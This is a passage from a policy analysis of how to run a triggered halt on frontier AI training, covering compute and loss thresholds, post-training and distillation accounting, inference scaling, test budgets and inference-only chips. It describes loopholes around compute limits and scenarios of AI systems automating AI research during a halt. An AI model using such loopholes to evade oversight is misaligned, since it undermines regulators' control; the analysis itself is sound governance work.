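
The run of 4×10^25 is the efficient rival from the discussion of effective compute. The loss limit stops it a fifth of the way through, and no one has to measure the rival's methods first. The compute limit stops the run of 6×10^25, even though that run would have stayed within the loss limit. Exempting such runs would reward developers for making their models look worse, so a run should have to stop if it exceeds either limit.

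A limit on loss also resolves the case of the rival that had finished pretraining but not begun post-training when the halt began. If its base model also has a loss of about 0.76, it is clearly past a limit of 0.83. The regulator can't undo that pretraining, but it can prohibit further training of the base model.

The rule would still need a compute threshold below which nobody checks loss, because assessors can't test every small model. With a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to be about 40 times as efficient as the trigger model's developer to reach a loss of 0.83 without a check. Magic's claimed advantage over DeepSeek is slightly larger than that, so even this threshold might miss an exceptionally efficient developer.

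## How should post-training compute be counted?

Because a loss limit can miss the gains from post-training, a halt needs a separate rule for them. Suppose a rival finished pretraining a base model with 4×10^26 FLOP a week before the halt and now wants to give it another 2×10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The rule must specify whether to count only the new run, which is less than half the band's lower edge of 5×10^25 FLOP, or the model's total compute, which is more than eight times that edge.

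### What post-training spends compute on

Fine-tuning takes the same 6 operations per parameter per token as pretraining, but uses far less data. Fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model on a billion tokens of good answers requires 6×10^21 FLOP, which the trigger model's 100,000 chips could do in two and a half minutes.

Reinforcement learning takes more compute because the model generates many attempts at each problem. Suppose the rival's model also has a trillion parameters, and the rival gives it 2 million problems, with 100 attempts at each and 20,000 tokens per attempt. Generating those 4 trillion tokens takes 8×10^24 FLOP, at 2 operations per parameter per token. Training on half of the attempts, at 6 operations per parameter per token, takes another 1.2×10^25, for a total of 2×10^25. A rule that counted only the operations that update the weights could miss the 40% of the compute used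 for generation. The whole run would occupy the 100,000 chips for just under six days, so a regulator would have to settle the counting rule before the halt begins.

Developers also use models to write training material, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. Generating each token of this synthetic data takes 2 operations per parameter of the model that writes it, even if the developer later throws the token away.

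### What a FLOP of post-training buys

In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. They argued that known scaling laws relate performance to pretraining compute, so there was no empirical basis for adding pretraining and post-training compute together. Post-training also used little compute, usually about 1% of the pretraining amount and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. They also argued that measuring it would be impractical, because many companies repeatedly fine-tune the same base model.

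The argument that post-training is too small to count has become weaker. In Epoch AI's illustration of the switch to reasoning training, post-training rises from 1% of the total cost to 9%. The trigger model's 20% share is an assumption of the example. Companies rarely publish the split, so outsiders don't know what share is typical now.

The gain per FLOP is even less certain, but it can be very large. If a method uses 1% of pretraining compute and improves the model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, which is the low end of the range Heim and Koessler cite, each FLOP spent on it is worth about 400 FLOP of pretraining. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) mentions a method called UL2R that drastically improved performance on some tasks using 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute. These results come from selected methods,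 mostly older than today's reasoning models, so we shouldn't expect the same ratio from further reinforcement learning. But they do show that adding the compute from the two stages one for one gives a poor guide to capability. OpenAI's flat loss curve during two years of rapid progress suggests the same.

### Three ways to count

The regulator could count only the new run. The rival's reinforcement learning would then be allowed, because its 2×10^25 FLOP is below the edge of 5×10^25. This rule is easy to apply, even to a model whose history nobody knows. However, the trigger model's post-training took 10^26 FLOP, and the rival could repeat all of it in three runs of about 3.3×10^25 each. The regulator could prevent that by adding up all runs on the same model since the halt began, but the rival could still do almost half of the trigger model's post-training on a base model that took as much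 compute as the trigger model's base.

Counting everything in the model's history gives 4.2×10^26, well inside the band, so the run has to stop. Splitting the run into pieces doesn't help the rival. The rule also works sensibly near the edge of the band. A model that had used 4×10^25 before the halt could use up to 10^25 more, in any mix of pretraining and post-training. But if a model is already above the edge, the rule prohibits all further training, even a correction that takes a few seconds.

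The other option is a separate limit for training that starts from an existing model. It can allow small updates and still stop a run like the rival's. But the number is hard to choose, and existing proposals differ by more than a factor of a thousand.

### MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues prohibits post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its limit for training in general. Any training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, so a developer can't resume an old pretraining run and claim the higher limit. According to the draft's notes, post-training has a separate limit because between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Governments can't stop people from using those models, but they can stop large modifications.

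At MIRI's price of about a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, the limit allows roughly $100,000 of post-training per run. For a trillion-parameter model, that would pay for fine-tuning on about 17 billion tokens or reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems under the rival's recipe. That is enough to teach a model a house style, correct a bad habit or adapt it to a company's documents. The rival wants to train on 2 million problems, which would take 200 times the limit.

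A flat limit allows much more post-training on small models than on large ones. With the same 10^23 FLOP, a developer could train a 10-billion-parameter model on 1.7 trillion tokens, which might change it a great deal. This difference probably suits a halt, since it is the large models that are close to the trigger.

The prohibition applies to "any post-training run", which seems to leave a developer free to do several runs in a row on the same model. Inspectors could refuse the second one, since runs above 10^22 FLOP need their approval, but a rule for a halt should add up the compute from all the runs.

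MIRI set a post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP alongside a general limit of 10^24. The same ratio applied to a band with an edge of 5×10^25 would give a post-training limit of 5×10^24 FLOP for models already above the edge. That is 1.25% of the rival's pretraining, slightly more than the share that used to be normal, and a twentieth of the compute used in the trigger model's post-training. The rival would have to stop a quarter of the way through its post-training run. The one-to-ten ratio is not based on any experiment, and if the trigger model's developer got most of the dangerous capability from a small part of its post-training, even 5×10^24 would be too much.

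### How European and Californian rules count

The EU's AI Act refers to "cumulative" training compute, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The Commission treats a model's life as starting with the large pretraining run and including later training by the same developer. So if the rival does its own reinforcement learning, the total is 4.2×10^26, and the duties that applied to the base model for exceeding 10^25 still apply.

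Different rules apply when another company modifies the model. That company takes on a developer's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a base model of 4×10^26 FLOP, that threshold is about 1.3×10^26 FLOP. An outside company that added 2×10^25 FLOP, or 5% of the original compute, would not become the provider of a new model. Even the trigger model's entire post-training, at 10^26 FLOP, would fall below the threshold if an outside company carried it out.

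The result reverses if the modifying company doesn't know the base model's compute and can't estimate it. If the act treats the base model as posing systemic risk, the threshold then becomes a third of 10^25, or 3.3×10^24 FLOP. The run of 2×10^25 FLOP is six times that, so the company would become the provider and have to assess and reduce the model's risks. The same training on the same weights has different legal consequences depending on whether the original developer published the base model's compute. That is tolerable when the consequence is paperwork, but in a halt this rule would reward a company for producing the highest estimate of the base model's compute that it could defend.

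The Commission chose a relative threshold because the compute needed to train on a given amount of new data rises with the size of the model, so a fixed threshold would allow more modification of small models than of large ones. It expects few modifications to cross the threshold at present. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

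California's SB 53 also counts post-training towards a model's total compute, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) confirms. The rival's base model was already above California's threshold of 10^26 operations, so the new run doesn't change its status under that threshold. The same reinforcement learning would take a base model of 9×10^25 operations over the threshold, to a total of 1.1×10^26.

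SB 53 is less clear about who is responsible for a base model that changes hands. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law regulates developers that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model. A company that adds reinforcement learning to someone else's base model has trained it in the ordinary sense, but its lawyers might argue that the original developer did the real training. A halt could avoid this argument by applying to anyone who changes a model's weights.

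California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. As Pistillo and Villalobos describe it, fine-tuning a model already above 10^26 operations would have created a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Fine-tuning a smaller model apparently wouldn't have counted, so a developer could have pretrained a model with 9×10^25 operations, fine-tuned it with the same amount, and stayed outside the bill's scope with a total of 1.8×10^26.

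Pistillo and Villalobos themselves propose that US rules count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, in one run or several. They start from the experiments behind the Chinchilla scaling law, where loss varies by about 1% from chance alone, so an improvement has to be about 2% before anyone can be confident that it is real. With a scaling exponent of 0.15, cutting loss by 2% takes 14.4% more compute:

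0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

This measures how much more pretraining it takes to produce a detectable change in loss. We can learn very little from it about reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve a model without lowering its loss. For the rival's base model, 15% of pretraining compute is 6×10^25 FLOP, which is above the lower edge of the band.

Only MIRI wrote its limit as a prohibition, but a legislature acting quickly might use any of these numbers as the limit in a halt. The table shows how each would affect the rival's run.

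| Rule | Compute counted (FLOP) | Limit for this model (FLOP) | Reinforcement learning run |
|---|---|---|---|
| New run only | 2×10^25 | 5×10^25 | May finish |
| Whole history | 4.2×10^26 | 5×10^25 | May not start |
| MIRI's post-training limit | 2×10^25 | 10^23 | May not start |
| A tenth of the band's edge | 2×10^25 | 5×10^24 | Stops a quarter of the way through |
| SB 1047's fine-tuning line | 2×10^25 | 3×10^25 | May finish |
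| Pistillo and Villalobos, 15% | 2×10^25 | 6×10^25 | May finish |
| European Commission, one third | 2×10^25 | 1.3×10^26 | May finish |

The thresholds written to decide who has legal duties would all let the run finish. A separate count is also more practical than a total. The Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are accurate to within 30%. On a total of 4.2×10^26, that allows an error of about 1.3×10^26, more than six times the compute of the run in dispute. An inspector can avoid this problem by measuring only what the chips have done since the halt began.

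### Distillation and synthetic data

Suppose a developer distils a trillion-parameter model that, like the trigger model, took 5×10^26 FLOP to train. This teacher model generates 10 trillion tokens, and the developer trains a 50-billion-parameter student on them. The student's own training takes 3×10^24 FLOP, far below the edge.

If the teacher's data isn't public, the Commission would add the compute used to generate it, including for discarded data. That adds 2×10^25 FLOP, for a total of 2.3×10^25. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count all 100. If our developer generated three times as much text as it used, generating it would take 6×10^25 FLOP, which alone would put the student inside the band.

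The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher, which is by far the largest part of the total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would count it, which brings the student in the example to about 5.2×10^26 FLOP. The paper recommends counting everything a developer spends on the way to the final system, because a narrower count encourages developers to move work outside it. For example, the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that V3 partly learned from. The paper credited an earlier draft of the Commission's guidelines with counting teacher models, but the final version allows developers to leave out the training of a teacher.

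Pistillo and Villalobos suggest instead that regulators count a student's training compute at up to about ten times its actual value, which here gives 3×10^25, still outside the band. The factor of ten is rough. In one set of experiments they cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a saving of 2.5x. Another model, MiniMA, took 50 times less compute than the model it learned from. They propose a similar adjustment for enlarging a trained model and then continuing its training, which they estimate saves 20% to 76% of the compute.

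For a halt, adding all of the teacher's past compute to the student's total would be too strict. A tiny model that sorts customer emails would fall inside the band because a large model had labelled its examples. The multiplier is too lenient, since it misses the student above. A regulator could instead treat distillation from any model above the edge as post-training of that model, with the same limit of 5×10^24 FLOP. The student's 2.3×10^25 FLOP would then exceed the limit, while the email sorter would be far below it. The rule could not cover text that other people's models have already put on the internet. The Commission excludes such text because it may be indistinguishable from other public data, and an inspector would also have trouble telling them apart.

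### Merged, discarded and inherited models

Developers sometimes train several copies of a model separately and then average their weights. Suppose a base model took 2×10^25 FLOP, and its developer trains each of five copies in a different field for another 8×10^24 FLOP before merging them. Each copy's total is 2.8×10^25 FLOP, but the merged model took 6×10^25 in total. The Commission counts the compute behind all of the combined weights, and a halt should do the same. Otherwise a developer could exceed the threshold by merging copies that were each below it.

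Discarded runs are harder to count. Casper and colleagues would include branches that a developer abandons, while the Commission leaves out exploratory research and failed experiments whose results the developer throws away. If a company trains ten versions of a model with 4×10^25 FLOP each and keeps the best, that model is probably less capable than one trained in a single run of 4×10^26. The Commission's method therefore better reflects the capability of the finished model, which is what matters for a halt. But a company could describe almost any run as exploratory and then reuse its data or weights. Casper and colleagues want developers to give auditors an itemised account that they can check, listing the purpose and compute of each activity and justifying anything left out. A regulator could then exclude a discarded run and add it back if the final model used any of its outputs.

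The Commission also excludes the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts during reinforcement learning. That seems reasonable while those models are small. But a halt would give developers a reason to put more of their compute into scoring, so the exclusion would need a size limit.

When a developer builds on an openly available base model, Casper and colleagues would exempt the compute used to train that model, partly because the records are often unreliable and partly because anyone can already use it. They suggest an exception for resources that the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before the new project, so that a company can't publish its own base model just to keep its compute out of the count. They leave open how to treat further training of an open model already above a threshold.

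In a halt, that open question is the important one. If the rival's base model were open and the exemption applied, any company could download it, add 2×10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning and count only the addition. Open access makes this worse because more companies might do it. The limit on post-training should therefore apply to the weights, whoever first trained them. If nobody knows how much compute a base model took, the regulator can estimate it from the number of parameters and a plausible amount of data, or presume that the model is above the edge if it performs like models that are.

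### Small updates and exemptions

A strict cumulative rule would stop a lot of harmless work. Suppose users discover a way to make an existing model explain how to culture a pathogen, and its developer wants to fix this by training it on 10,000 example refusals of 1,000 tokens each. On a trillion-parameter model, the fix takes 6×10^19 FLOP, or about a second and a half on the trigger model's chips. If the model is above the edge, the rule forbids the fix, and the model stays in use with a known danger.

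Pistillo and Villalobos make a related objection to counting all fine-tuning. It would include the training that aligns models with human preferences, and there is far too much of it to track. When they wrote, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. A halt aimed at models near the frontier would involve fewer developers, but some of them sell fine-tuning as a service, which gives each customer a slightly different copy of the model.

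Casper and colleagues would let developers leave out of the count any compute spent on work that only reduces risks to society and doesn't also make the model more capable. Teaching a model to refuse criminal requests would qualify. They acknowledge that companies can present ordinary improvements as safety work, so they would require developers to justify each exemption in a form auditors can check. Much post-training is hard to classify even in good faith. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it safer in some ways but also brings out abilities that were hard to use before.

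A small compute allowance that developers could use for any purpose would avoid most of these arguments. MIRI's monitoring line of 10^22 FLOP would be a reasonable starting point, since it would cover more than 160 safety fixes of the size above. Each developer would log its updates, which would count towards the model's limit of 5×10^24 FLOP. Larger safety projects would need approval. Before and after this training, an assessor could run the test that set off the halt. If the model's score rose, the developer would have to restore the earlier weights.

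Scher and colleagues allow exceptions for narrow uses, including medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and these can exceed even the general limit if inspectors oversee them. The technical body grants the exceptions, but the agreement's executive council can veto them. *Article IV* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is another version of the same draft and requires a two-thirds vote of the council instead.

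Training for a narrow purpose isn't necessarily safe, because a small amount of training can have its largest effects on narrow tasks. Pistillo and Villalobos give the example of Minerva, a language model from Google that improved greatly at mathematics after fine-tuning that took less than 10% of its training compute. If a halt began because a model could break into defended networks, a company that asked to fine-tune its model only on finding software bugs should still be refused. Training a model to read X-rays would be much easier to approve, provided the developer starts from a model no larger or more capable than the job needs.

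## What does extra compute at inference do to the band?

The rules so far cover computation that changes a model's weights or makes data for changing them. A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and spend more compute each time the model runs. The model can reason for longer before it answers, or attempt a task a thousand times while a program picks out the attempt that worked. Many copies can run as agents that split a large job and check each other's work. A model that finished training just below the band could therefore become considerably more capable without further training.

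Extra compute at inference causes three problems for a halt. First, whether a model fails the trigger test depends on how much inference the evaluators allow. Second, a model below the band's lower edge may reach the trigger capability by using more inference than the trigger model did. Third, a developer can train its next model on the better answers that extra inference produces.

### How much training can inference replace?

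*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) gives an early estimate of how much more compute per answer would make up for less training. It covers five techniques, including written step-by-step reasoning and repeated attempts. The last column of the table applies the paper's rates to the trigger model's 5×10^26 FLOP.

| Kind of task | Extra compute per answer | Training compute replaced | Smallest run that could match the trigger model (FLOP) |
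|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or skills | 10x to 100x | About 10x | 5×10^25 |
| Reasoning in steps, or work that splits into easier parts | 100x to 1,000x | About 100x | 5×10^24 |
| Answers that are cheap to check, with many cheap attempts | 100,000x to 1,000,000x | 1,000x to 10,000x | 5×10^22 to 5×10^23 |

Villalobos and Atkinson had seen the rates in the last row only for programming problems and formal mathematical proofs, where a computer can check each answer. Combining techniques usually gives less than the sum of their separate gains, because the techniques often work in the same way. They expected a combination to replace at most a factor of 100 to 1,000 in training compute. This is a reason to doubt that a large team of agents can make up for an unlimited shortfall in training.

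These estimates predate today's reasoning models. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested them against public benchmark results. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best models trained with about 10^25 FLOP scored 70% using 111,300 output tokens, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. On a test of reasoning over long documents, models trained with 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens as models trained with ten times the compute.

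Ruiloba Portilla concludes that cutting training compute tenfold requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, or 25 times as much. However, 1.6 million tokens is only 14 times 111,300 tokens, which is closer to 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures count tokens rather than FLOP. A model trained with less compute usually has fewer parameters and needs fewer operations per token, so the true increase in compute may be even smaller.

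In every half-year of model releases that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens, although newer models could generally use more tokens before that happened. At any given token budget, models with more training compute scored higher.

The benefit of longer reasoning varied a lot between tasks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b. For the same proportional increase in tokens, the larger model's score rose about five times as much as the smaller model's on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer service. The larger model tended to gain more on the harder tests. The capabilities that would trigger a halt presumably involve hard tasks too, so an average exchange rate between inference and training compute may overstate what a small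 model can do.

### A model just below the edge

Suppose a rival has trained a model with 4.9×10^25 FLOP, just below the band's lower edge of 5×10^25. The trigger model used roughly ten times as much training compute. At the rate for ordinary language tasks, the rival's model would need 10 to 100 times as much compute per answer to match it.

If the trigger model used a million tokens on each task in its test, each attempt took about 2×10^18 FLOP. The rival would therefore need between 2×10^19 and 2×10^20 FLOP per task. Sixteen H100s running as efficiently as in the training example could do that in 52 minutes to nine hours. Chips are usually less efficient at generating text, but even if the job took ten times as long, almost anyone with the model's weights could afford it.

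The rival might still fail. A model that guides a novice through making a pathogen needs specific knowledge, and a smaller model may never have learned it. Checking its advice also takes laboratory work. Villalobos and Atkinson found that when a model makes repeated attempts that are expensive to check, extra inference could replace at most a factor of ten in training compute, and doing so took about 28 times as much inference. On those figures, the rival could only just catch up.

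Breaking into a network is a more worrying case, because the attacker finds out immediately whether an attempt worked. Failed attempts may alert the defenders, but an attacker can avoid this by practising on a copy of the same software. Extra compute at inference could then replace far more training compute than a tenfold band allows for.

The rival's advantage also depends on how much inference compute the trigger model used in its own test. If the evaluators let the trigger model reason until its score stopped rising, it already had most of the benefit, and the rival's score may plateau before catching up. If they asked for a quick answer, the rival has much more room to substitute inference compute for training compute.

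### The budget in the trigger test

Suppose a model breaks into the test network in 2% of its attempts. With one attempt, it will almost certainly pass the safety test. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 87%:

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

Evaluators could report the same model as safe or dangerous depending on how many attempts they allow it. With a small budget, they may miss a danger that a determined attacker would find, and with an enormous one, they may trigger a halt over something nobody could afford to do.

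The band also depends on how many tokens evaluators allow at inference. If they had allowed 25 times as many, an earlier model trained with about 5×10^25 FLOP might have triggered the halt, assuming the newer exchange rate applied to the task. The lower edge of a tenfold band would then have been 5×10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the figure used so far.

The rule should therefore state the budget for tokens, attempts, agents and tools before any test. A limit of 10^21 FLOP per task would allow a trillion-parameter model to generate 500 million tokens. At MIRI's price for training compute, that much compute costs about $1,000, though inference would probably cost more. A criminal group could easily pay that, so a hacking test with a smaller budget would be hard to defend. Evaluators should also record the score at several smaller budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the test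 has not measured the model's limit.

Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that regulators can't judge a model's risk from quick answers alone if people could run it with a lot of inference compute. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act already requires developers to account for inference compute.

### Ord's argument and the replies

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord first set out the problem that extra inference compute poses for training-compute thresholds. His October revision gives an example in which a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times as much inference and performs like one trained with 10^27. If that were possible in general, the model would stay under a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP while matching models well above it.

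Ord expects that developers would at first use this much compute only on a few important tasks. They could give a difficult problem 100,000 times the usual compute while answering everything else normally. With pretraining, by contrast, a larger model takes more compute to run on every task. The need for extra inference also limits the immediate effect on the world, because if a model needs 100 times as much inference to reach a new level of ability, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks at that level.

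The weights might also be less valuable to a thief, since running the model would still be expensive. But someone who wanted help with a single weapon would need only a few good answers. Many of the capabilities that could trigger a halt are dangerous even if someone uses them only once, so the small number of copies is much less reassuring than it would be for, say, AI's effect on jobs.

Ruiloba Portilla thinks the plateaus weaken Ord's example somewhat, because a model trained with 10^24 FLOP may stop improving long before it matches one trained with 10^27. Ord also expects plateaus but points out that companies are finding ways to delay them. OpenAI's o3, for example, could use 10,000 times as much compute at inference as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Neither Ruiloba Portilla nor Ord wants to abandon training thresholds. Ord would keep them because large models also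 benefit from extra compute at inference, so the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training compute.

Their disagreement is therefore mostly about how much inference can achieve, and Ruiloba Portilla's data can't settle that. The study covers single benchmark runs, so it leaves out repeated attempts with a check on each, which replaced the most training in the 2023 estimates. It also relies on estimated training compute for most closed models. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it during a fellowship at MIRI, whose proposed treaty depends on training thresholds, but still recommends that those thresholds allow for gains from inference.

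Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts much of Ord's analysis but questions whether the cost of inference will remain a barrier, because the price of reaching a given capability falls quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed score on the Artificial Analysis index falls by a median of 73x a year, or 27x in a weighted average that leaves out one distorted score level. At 27x, an answer with 25 times the usual budget would cost less in a year than an ordinary answer does today. Some of that fall comes from new, smaller models, so a halt should slow it, but developers would still have better chips and software for running existing models.

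### Would dangerous inference be visible?

Barnett suggests that inference scaling may be less of a threat if reaching a dangerous capability takes a lot of compute, because developers might then be able to reach it only on large clusters that governments already monitor.

This is plausible for the largest increases. The million-fold increase in the last row of the table, applied to the trigger model's 2×10^18 FLOP per task, comes to 2×10^24 FLOP. That would take sixteen H100s about ten years but the trigger model's 100,000 chips only 14 hours, so an attacker would need a large data centre to finish quickly. But the rival just below the band needs at most a hundredfold increase, which the same sixteen chips could provide in a day or so. Monitoring large clusters won't prevent this unless someone also controls access to the rival's weights.

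Ord adds that inference is easier than training to spread across many locations, which makes data-centre monitoring less effective. Separate attempts at a problem can run in different places because the copies of the model don't have to exchange weight updates.

Barnett is much more worried about models that can automate AI research. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few. If it can do useful research, it could make algorithms more efficient through inference alone, and restrictions on human researchers would no longer achieve much.

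The chips that a halt leaves idle could make this more likely. In principle, the 100,000 chips from the running example could generate 2×10^7 tokens per second with a trillion-parameter model, enough to run 400,000 copies at once if each generates 50 tokens per second. Real systems would run far fewer, and the copies would still need some compute for experiments, but even 20,000 of them would amount to a very large research staff.

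Barnett would leave inference on existing models alone unless one of them was catastrophically dangerous. In that case, he would at least monitor the developer's inference, because other governments couldn't be sure the company had deleted every copy of the model. In a triggered halt, there is good reason to think such a model exists, so monitoring should begin on the first day. The regulator could look for prohibited work, such as AI research, or check that the chips run only approved models.

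### When inference feeds the next model

Ord also describes a way for inference to improve a model permanently. A developer runs a model with extra inference, trains a new model to give the same answers without the extra inference, and then repeats the process with the new model.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go in this way. The program played 25,000 games against itself, searching through possible moves, and DeepMind then trained its network to predict what the search had found. After 40 days of repeating this, it had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. The final network reached 3,055 without any search, so much of the benefit of the extra inference had ended up in the weights.

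Unlike Go, most uses of a language model have no clear winner. Ord points out that nobody had seen a company make this work for language models, and the process may plateau early or take too long. Mathematics and programming seem the most promising areas because a computer can check the answers.

Ruiloba Portilla can't tell from public data whether companies use such a loop, but finds that conditions for it are improving. Developers are training smaller models on more data, so inference takes less compute. The ratio of a model's size to the size that would make the best use of its training compute has been falling to about 0.58 times its previous value each year.

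The earlier rule for synthetic data would count the compute used to write each new training set, but that isn't quite enough if the count restarts at zero for every new model. If each round takes 1.2×10^25 FLOP, including generating the answers, a developer could repeat it indefinitely without any model exceeding 5×10^25. If the regulator instead adds up all the rounds since the halt began, four rounds come to 4.8×10^25, which leaves only 0.2×10^25 for a fifth. Ordinary answers to customers would not count unless the developer trained a model on them.

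### Widening the band or limiting inference

A regulator should set a test budget and count inference that feeds training, since both place little burden on honest developers. Neither measure stops someone from using extra inference compute to get more capability out of a finished model. Preventing that would take either a wider band or limits on inference itself.

If extra inference can replace a factor of ten in training compute, a regulator who wants to keep the whole tenfold margin for better algorithms has to lower the edge to 5×10^24 FLOP. The lower edge is easy to apply on the first day, but it would stop many smaller runs. It would still be inadequate for tasks whose answers are easy to check, where the edge might have to be as low as 5×10^22 FLOP. It also would not cover models that developers finished before the halt.

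Ord considers a second, lower threshold for models post-trained to reason at length, such as 10^24 FLOP of pretraining when the ordinary threshold is 10^26. This would stop fewer runs than lowering the threshold for every model. Ord warns that it would make the rules more complex. A developer could also pretrain a model under the ordinary threshold and add the reasoning training later, so the regulator would have to keep checking how the model was trained afterward.

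A limit on inference can deal with finished models and automated research. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists it as a capacity that governments may need in addition to restricting training. But AI companies earn money from inference and their customers depend on it, so a general limit would give up one of the main advantages of a triggered halt.

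AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a more selective version as a temporary measure. Companies would have to spend all their compute on inference for outside users, leaving none for training or their own research. This would keep a company from using its idle chips to automate AI research. A customer could still buy that inference to do AI research, so the regulator would have to watch for very large customers, especially any connected to the developer.

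Checking these limits is not yet routine. *Beyond Training* (2026) looks at attestation, in which secure hardware produces proof of what a chip has run. Cloud companies already have suitable hardware, but they don't offer this proof through the interfaces that customers use to run models. The paper regards adding it as a product decision that requires no new invention. A government that wanted to limit inference during a halt could require companies to add it now.

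For a halt of a few months, the most useful limit is probably on the trigger model and others with similar abilities. Regulators could let customers keep using older models while restricting internal research with the dangerous ones. These limits would not cover models just below the band, and the simplest protection against those is a wider margin.

### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause", which aims to stop frontier training for about ten years. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. These would restrict operations needed for training, and could be set up to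 run only approved models.

Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen describe one version of an inference-only chip in a commentary published by Mint. A manufacturer would build an approved model's design and weights into the circuits. Such chips already exist but are not very attractive while companies keep replacing their models. A long pause would make them a better investment. As inference-only chips became available, governments would phase out older chips, perhaps keeping some in internationally supervised "scientific preserves" for declared research.

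The plan relies on how few companies can make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think stopping production is feasible because TSMC dominates advanced packaging, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. The working paper assumes that the US and China both want to pause if each can verify the other's compliance.

Fixed weights seem safer than another proposed design, which would limit how fast chips communicate so that nobody could combine them into a large training cluster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that no such chips exist yet, and that training methods that need less communication are advancing quickly. Companies have already used these methods to pretrain models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

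The hardwired pause would also reduce a danger that *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds in ordinary pauses. Countries usually keep adding compute while they comply, so each year a country that decides to cheat can catch up with the frozen frontier faster. If all new chips can only do inference, the advantage from added compute stops growing.

But the plan leaves much of the inference problem unsolved. Approved models could reason for longer and run in greater numbers as inference chips became cheaper, so a model that was safe with the first year's compute budget might not be safe with the fifth year's. Regulators would have to keep testing approved models with larger budgets, and replacing a model built into a chip means replacing the chip. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while total compute capacity rose 2.6-fold.

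An inference-only chip can also generate training data. It can't train a model on that data, but somebody could copy it to an older chip that can. Holliday says AI systems couldn't improve themselves by training successors on the new chips. They could still look for better training methods and test some of them on older hardware or in the scientific preserves.

According to the paper, the length of the pause depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Even at 3x a year, the compute needed to reproduce the trigger model would fall about 59,000-fold in ten years, to 8.5×10^21 FLOP. A regulator would therefore still need a compute threshold for the remaining training-capable chips, and probably restrictions on research.

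New chips could not help much at the start of a triggered halt either. Fithian says that inference-only chips would take time to produce and that the tools for checking existing chips are still in development. Until both were ready, the regulator would have to control the data centres already in use, where the same chips can both train and run models.

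## How should the band tighten over time, and how low can it go?

If efficiency improves 10x a year, a lower edge fixed at 5×10^25 FLOP covers the trigger capability for about a year. To keep the tenfold margin for longer, the edge has to fall as fast as the compute that the capability requires:

edge after t years = 5×10^25 / g^t

At 10x a year, the edge would be 1.6×10^25 after six months and 5×10^24 after a year. Nobody knows g in advance, and it may change during the halt. A regulator could guess g and publish a schedule, or measure g and adjust the edge to match. Otherwise somebody needs the authority to change the edge, either at regular reviews or overnight when a new result makes the old one unsafe.

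### A schedule or an index

With a schedule, the halt order would list the figures in advance. If the edge fell 10x a year in three-month steps, it would go from 5×10^25 to 2.8×10^25, 1.6×10^25, 8.9×10^24 and 5×10^24. These reductions would happen without any official acting, so once the order was issued, companies could only lobby for a new one.

Developers can also plan around a schedule, although it needs a rule for runs in progress. A company with 10,000 chips that began a run of 3.5×10^25 FLOP on the first day would need 101 days to finish it. The edge would drop to 2.8×10^25 on day 91, when the run would already have used more than that. Letting such runs finish would encourage developers to start as many as they could before each step. A simpler rule would require every run to fit under the edge that will apply on the day it is due to end.

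A schedule based on the wrong rate is still better than a fixed edge. If the true rate is 60x a year and the schedule assumes 10x, the tenfold margin lasts about 15 months, compared with less than seven with a fixed edge. If the true rate is only 3x, the margin grows to 33-fold after a year, and developers have to stop many runs unnecessarily.

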